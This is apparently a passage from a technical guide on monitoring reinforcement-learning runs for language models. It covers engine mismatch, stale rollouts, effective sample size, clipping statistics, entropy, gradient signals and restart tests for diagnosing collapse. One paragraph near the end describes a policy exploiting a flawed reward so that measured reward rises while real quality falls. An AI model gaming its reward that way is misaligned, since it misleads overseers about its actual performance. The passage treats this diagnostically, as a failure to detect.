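In Li's runs, a twofold difference in the KL limit decided whether training succeeded or failed. IcePop is also sensitive to its interval. Guo and colleagues report that the gap between the engines grew dramatically when they changed the interval to 0.4–5. They describe this as shrinking the accepted region, but 0.4–5 is wider than the usual 0.5–5, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

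An engine like VeXact would help engineers choose thresholds, because they could compare each setting with a run that has no numerical mismatch. Without such a reference, they can see whether a threshold keeps the reward rising but not how much useful data it discards. For stale rollouts, the equivalent reference is a run on fresh samples, which is the slow process that asynchronous training was meant to avoid.

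## Detecting that updates have left the valid region

Few training runs can be compared with a reference that has no mismatch or uses fresh samples, so engineers usually have to judge from logged quantities whether the surrogate is still valid. Most of these quantities take little extra compute, because the trainer already computes the token ratios and the gradient. Swift can log KL divergence, effective sample size and the share of truncated or masked samples without changing the loss.

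| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| KL between the engines at equal weights | average of $\log(\mu_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over sampled tokens |
| KL from sampling to trained policy | average of $\log(\mu_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta)$ over sampled tokens |
| Clipped or masked share | tokens that the clip, cap or mask affects, divided by all tokens |
| Effective sample size | $(\sum w)^2/(n\sum w^2)$, with $w$ the uncapped ratios |
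| Gradient norm | length of the gradient vector |
| Entropy | average of $-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$ over positions |
| Gradient similarity | cosine of the angle between successive gradients |

None of these measures the surrogate's error directly, and each can look healthy while a run is failing.

### KL between the engines

This quantity isolates numerical mismatch, but computing it requires the extra pass at the sampler's weights. Opposite errors also cancel in a plain average of log-ratios, but not in the $K_3$ score. For two tokens with log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5, the plain average is zero and the average $K_3$ is 0.13.

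The size of the gap does not determine the harm. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap of 8.9 nats over a long response with an 8-bit sampler, yet after score centering, the remaining gradient bias was no larger than the gradient noise. With a stale sampler, score centering began to fail near step 12, when the accumulated gap had reached about the same size. An alarm threshold that suits one source of mismatch can therefore be wrong for another.

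### Why average KL can look safe

The KL from the sampling policy to the trained policy should include both training-inference mismatch and staleness, but it omits the mismatch if the trainer recomputes the old probabilities instead of using the sampler's. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a GRPO run that recomputed them. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, but both KL estimates stayed close to those of the mismatch-free run for 700 steps. Both estimates rose noticeably in the run that used the sampler's probabilities.

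A different measurement revealed the first run's problem. The paper averaged $-(r_t-1)\hat A_t$, the part of the loss that depends on the ratio, separately for tokens with positive and negative advantage. Both averages stayed near zero when the ratio's denominator used the sampler's probabilities, but they moved apart when it used recomputed probabilities. The mismatch was therefore skewing the update even though the average KL looked normal.

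Even with the right denominator, average KL can stay small when a few ratios are very large, because it uses their logarithms. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 40 and the rest have 0.961, so that the ratios average one. The average KL is only 0.036, and the rare token lowers it because its log-ratio has the opposite sign from the others. The effective sample size, which uses the squared ratios, is 40% of the actual sample size. It would be 93% if the log-ratios were Gaussian with the same average KL.

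Li, Zhou and Lan derive the general relation. With $m$ for the average log-ratio of trained to sampling policy,

$$\text{ESS}=\exp\left(2m-\tfrac23\kappa_3-\tfrac12\kappa_4-\cdots\right).$$

The cumulants $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ describe the skew and the tails of the log-ratios, and both are zero for a Gaussian. A heavy tail of large ratios makes both positive, which lowers the effective sample size without changing the average KL.

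### KL on the sampler's prefixes

KL can also stay low during a collapse because engineers measure it on prefixes the sampler wrote. Suppose that at each of these prefixes, training has raised the probability of some odd token from 0.0001 to 0.01. The KL is about 0.0095 nats per token. But over 100 tokens, the trained policy writes at least one odd token in 63% of responses, compared with 1% for the sampler. Most of the trained policy's responses then continue from prefixes that are rare in the sampler's data, where the model may behave very differently.

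Two Qwen3-1.7B runs failed under Li, Zhou and Lan's combined correction when the sampler never received new weights. Their answers shrank to about 26 tokens, but their KL on the sampler's prefixes stayed within the range of runs that were still learning.

The group found the problem in responses from the trained policy itself. They measured the responses' KL divergence from the initial model and calculated how much of it came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. That share was at most 14% before the two collapses and about 90% when they occurred. The check requires fresh responses, but the group used only 256 at a time.

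### Effective sample size on Qwen3-1.7B

In another test, Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-1.7B with importance weights capped at 2 while the sampler kept its initial weights. The effective sample size over tokens matched the Gaussian estimate at step 10 but fell below one half at step 11, when the average log-ratio was −0.15. The Gaussian estimate would not fall below one half until the average log-ratio reached −0.35, which happened at step 14.

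The group reports that the trained model's deviation also left the noise floor (the normal difference between two runs on fresh samples) at step 11. The deviation was 1.4 times the floor at step 10, 24 times at step 20 and 152 times at step 30. By step 40 the model solved 0.5% of test problems, compared with 33.4% before training. But the group saved checkpoints only every five steps, so the deviation could have begun to grow anywhere between steps 10 and 15.

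*Stable Asynchrony* found the same order of events with whole-response weights. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH at a lag of ten steps, effective sample size collapsed first, then KL spiked and the reward dropped. Effective sample size did not collapse in the stable runs.

### When effective sample size misleads

The number depends on whether the weights belong to tokens or to whole responses. In the earlier example with an average squared token ratio of 1.0016, it is 0.998 over tokens but about 1/700 over responses of 4,096 tokens, so a threshold chosen for one cannot be used for the other. *Stable Asynchrony* uses response weights and compares the result with the value from an on-policy step, which can already be below one.

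Capping the weights limits the effect of extreme ratios but also makes them harder to detect from the effective sample size. In the example with one ratio of 40 per 1,000 tokens, a cap of 2 raises the apparent effective sample size from 0.40 to 0.999. Small batches can also miss extreme ratios. A token that appears once in a million draws is missing from about nine in ten batches of 100,000 tokens. The average of the uncapped ratios is a partial check because it should be close to one and falls below one when a batch misses the largest ratios.

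Every measure built on probability ratios fails when the recorded probabilities are wrong. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but their engine recorded probabilities from before the temperature adjustment. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with probability 0.80 against a single alternative is drawn with probability 0.91, yet the recorded ratio is still one. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, both GRPO and their own method collapsed at 0.6, and neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected the change in sampling.

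### Evidence for the one-half threshold

The evidence that the threshold of one half closely matches the start of failure comes from one model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 40 updates on arithmetic puzzles with responses of at most 377 tokens. Li, Zhou and Lan used plain stochastic gradient descent and did not compare this threshold with others.

For that model, copying the weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size fell below one half cut the final deviation under importance weighting from 115 times the floor to 2.6 times, but one of the three runs still collapsed. On Qwen3-8B, the same rule made little difference. Final accuracy was 50.4% with it and 51.0% without it, in one run each.

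The group also applied the threshold to individual responses, with a sampler at most four versions behind. The trainer postponed and regenerated any response whose effective sample size was below one half. This affected 0.3% of responses. Accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 55.9% without the rule.

There is no obvious reason for the same threshold to work everywhere. A threshold of one half corresponds to a variance of one in weights that average one. Gradient noise depends roughly on the batch size times the normalized effective sample size, so a large batch might tolerate a lower value than a small one. Longer runs add another difficulty, because Li, Zhou and Lan compute the threshold from staleness alone, and numerical mismatch may grow after step 40.

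Fakoor and colleagues avoid a threshold by capping each token's weight at the effective sample size and strengthening a KL penalty toward the sampler as the effective sample size falls. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with an FP8 sampler, GRPO's reward peaked at step 16 and was below its starting value from step 22. With their method, the reward stayed above 0.49 until step 35. They ran each configuration only once, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

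### Clipped and masked tokens

The share of clipped tokens is easy to log, but it depends heavily on which policy's probabilities are used as the ratio's denominator. If those probabilities are recomputed just before training on the batch, the share is zero at the first update, however stale the data are. PPO also does not clip large ratios when the advantage is negative, so the share excludes some of the most dangerous tokens.

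A small clipped share can also be misleading. Qi's group stabilized training by blocking at most 0.5% of updates, and IcePop masked fewer tokens as the gap between the engines widened. In a stale run with score centering, Li, Zhou and Lan found that 1% of tokens accounted for 78% of the staleness at step 5, but only 11% at step 40. Early in a run, a tiny clipped share may therefore contain most of the staleness. A sudden rise in the share is still worth investigating, and Guan's group resets its moving-average anchor when fewer than 90% of tokens are kept.

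### Gradient norm and entropy

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks. It recommends watching entropy, gradient norm, the spread of rewards within groups and KL to the reference model. KL to the reference model is the wrong distance for judging the surrogate, whose accuracy depends on how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the samples.

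The gradient norm does not always spike early enough to serve as a warning. In the zero-mismatch study, the REINFORCE runs with vLLM showed clear gradient anomalies as the reward fell, but the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities was already losing reward before its gradient norm spiked.

Gradient norms may be small after a collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which all four responses to each prompt became nearly identical, which left GRPO with no advantages to learn from. The gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. KL fell from 0.74 to 0.055 as the penalty pulled the model back toward its reference, and the final entropy of 1.27 was within the range of the other runs in the series.

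Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens. *What Broke & Why* treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse. But successful training also lowers entropy by making the model more confident. In one run in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), entropy reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The combination of falling entropy, saturated predictions and response lengths stuck at one value worked better in that paper, preceding failure by 15 to 30 steps, though it was calibrated on only four collapsed runs.

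A run can also fail without any sign in its entropy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes template collapse, in which responses stop depending on the prompt, and finds that controlling entropy does not prevent it.

### Similarity of successive gradients

Song and colleagues tested whether successive gradients point in similar directions before a collapse, using the cosine similarity between raw gradients, before the optimizer rescaled them. At high learning rates, the similarity stayed high through much of the run in the configurations that collapsed. It was also high early in stable runs, while the reward was climbing, so a high value early on does not necessarily signal a coming collapse.

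Near the stability boundary, the cosine gave only a late warning. With Llama-3.2-3B at interval 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the cosine fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse at update 320. The pattern was the same across all three random seeds and similar for Qwen3-8B.

A low cosine does not guarantee stability, because noisy weights dominate the raw gradient. In an illustration by Song and colleagues, a block of weights contributes one millionth of the gradient noise, but each weight in it has a signal ten times its own noise. If the other weights have no consistent signal, the cosine is about 0.0001, yet an Adam-type optimizer could still move this block at nearly full speed in one direction.

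The drift model also explains why the warning may be short. If the gradient signal strengthens only in the last 5% of the distance to failure, the 3B run above would have about 16 updates of warning, plus at most 32 more until the sampler next receives new weights.

### Surrogate failure or reward exploitation

When a policy exploits a flawed reward, the measured reward keeps rising while quality falls. To distinguish this from surrogate failure, engineers need a second measure of quality that the policy does not train on, such as human ratings or a separate test.

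Engineers should measure reward on fresh responses from the trained policy. If the sampler is stale, the training reward reflects the old weights, so it can stay high until the sampler receives the damaged ones. Engineers can compare the gain that the surrogate predicted with the change in reward on fresh responses. If the surrogate predicted a gain but the reward clearly fell, that suggests the surrogate is at fault. If both rise while an independent measure of quality falls, the problem is more likely to be the reward. For a success rate near one half and 1,024 independent responses before and after, the sampling error in the change is about 0.02, so this comparison works better over many updates than over one.

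Reward and quality can diverge even when the checker is correct. In Fakoor's clip experiments, the models trained on responses of at most 1,024 tokens. When tested with a limit of 16,384, every checkpoint scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. A policy that exploits its reward may also collapse later in the same run.

### A restart test

Logged quantities show that something has changed, but not always why. A more direct test is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. The first restart should change nothing, to confirm that the collapse happens again. Later restarts should remove one source of mismatch at a time, while keeping the optimizer state, data order, learning rate and number of responses per update the same.

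In the next run, the sampler receives new weights before every update and the trainer uses each batch once. Another run restores the original schedule but uses matched engines, such as VeXact with FSDP.

| Fresh samples, ordinary engines | Original schedule, matched engines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| stable | collapses | staleness |
| collapses | stable | numerical mismatch |
| stable | stable | the two sources together |
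| collapses | collapses | either source alone, or another cause |

In the last case, a run with both changes settles the question. If that run also collapses, the learning rate, the reward or a software fault is a more likely cause. The zero-mismatch study ran this kind of test from the start of training, comparing vLLM and VeXact with one update per batch.

The checkpoint has to come from before the damage began, not just before the reward reached zero. In that study's GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, a checkpoint from step 1,500 would precede the final collapse but already contain the damage from the first 650 steps. Each restarted run also has to continue well past the step where the original run collapsed.
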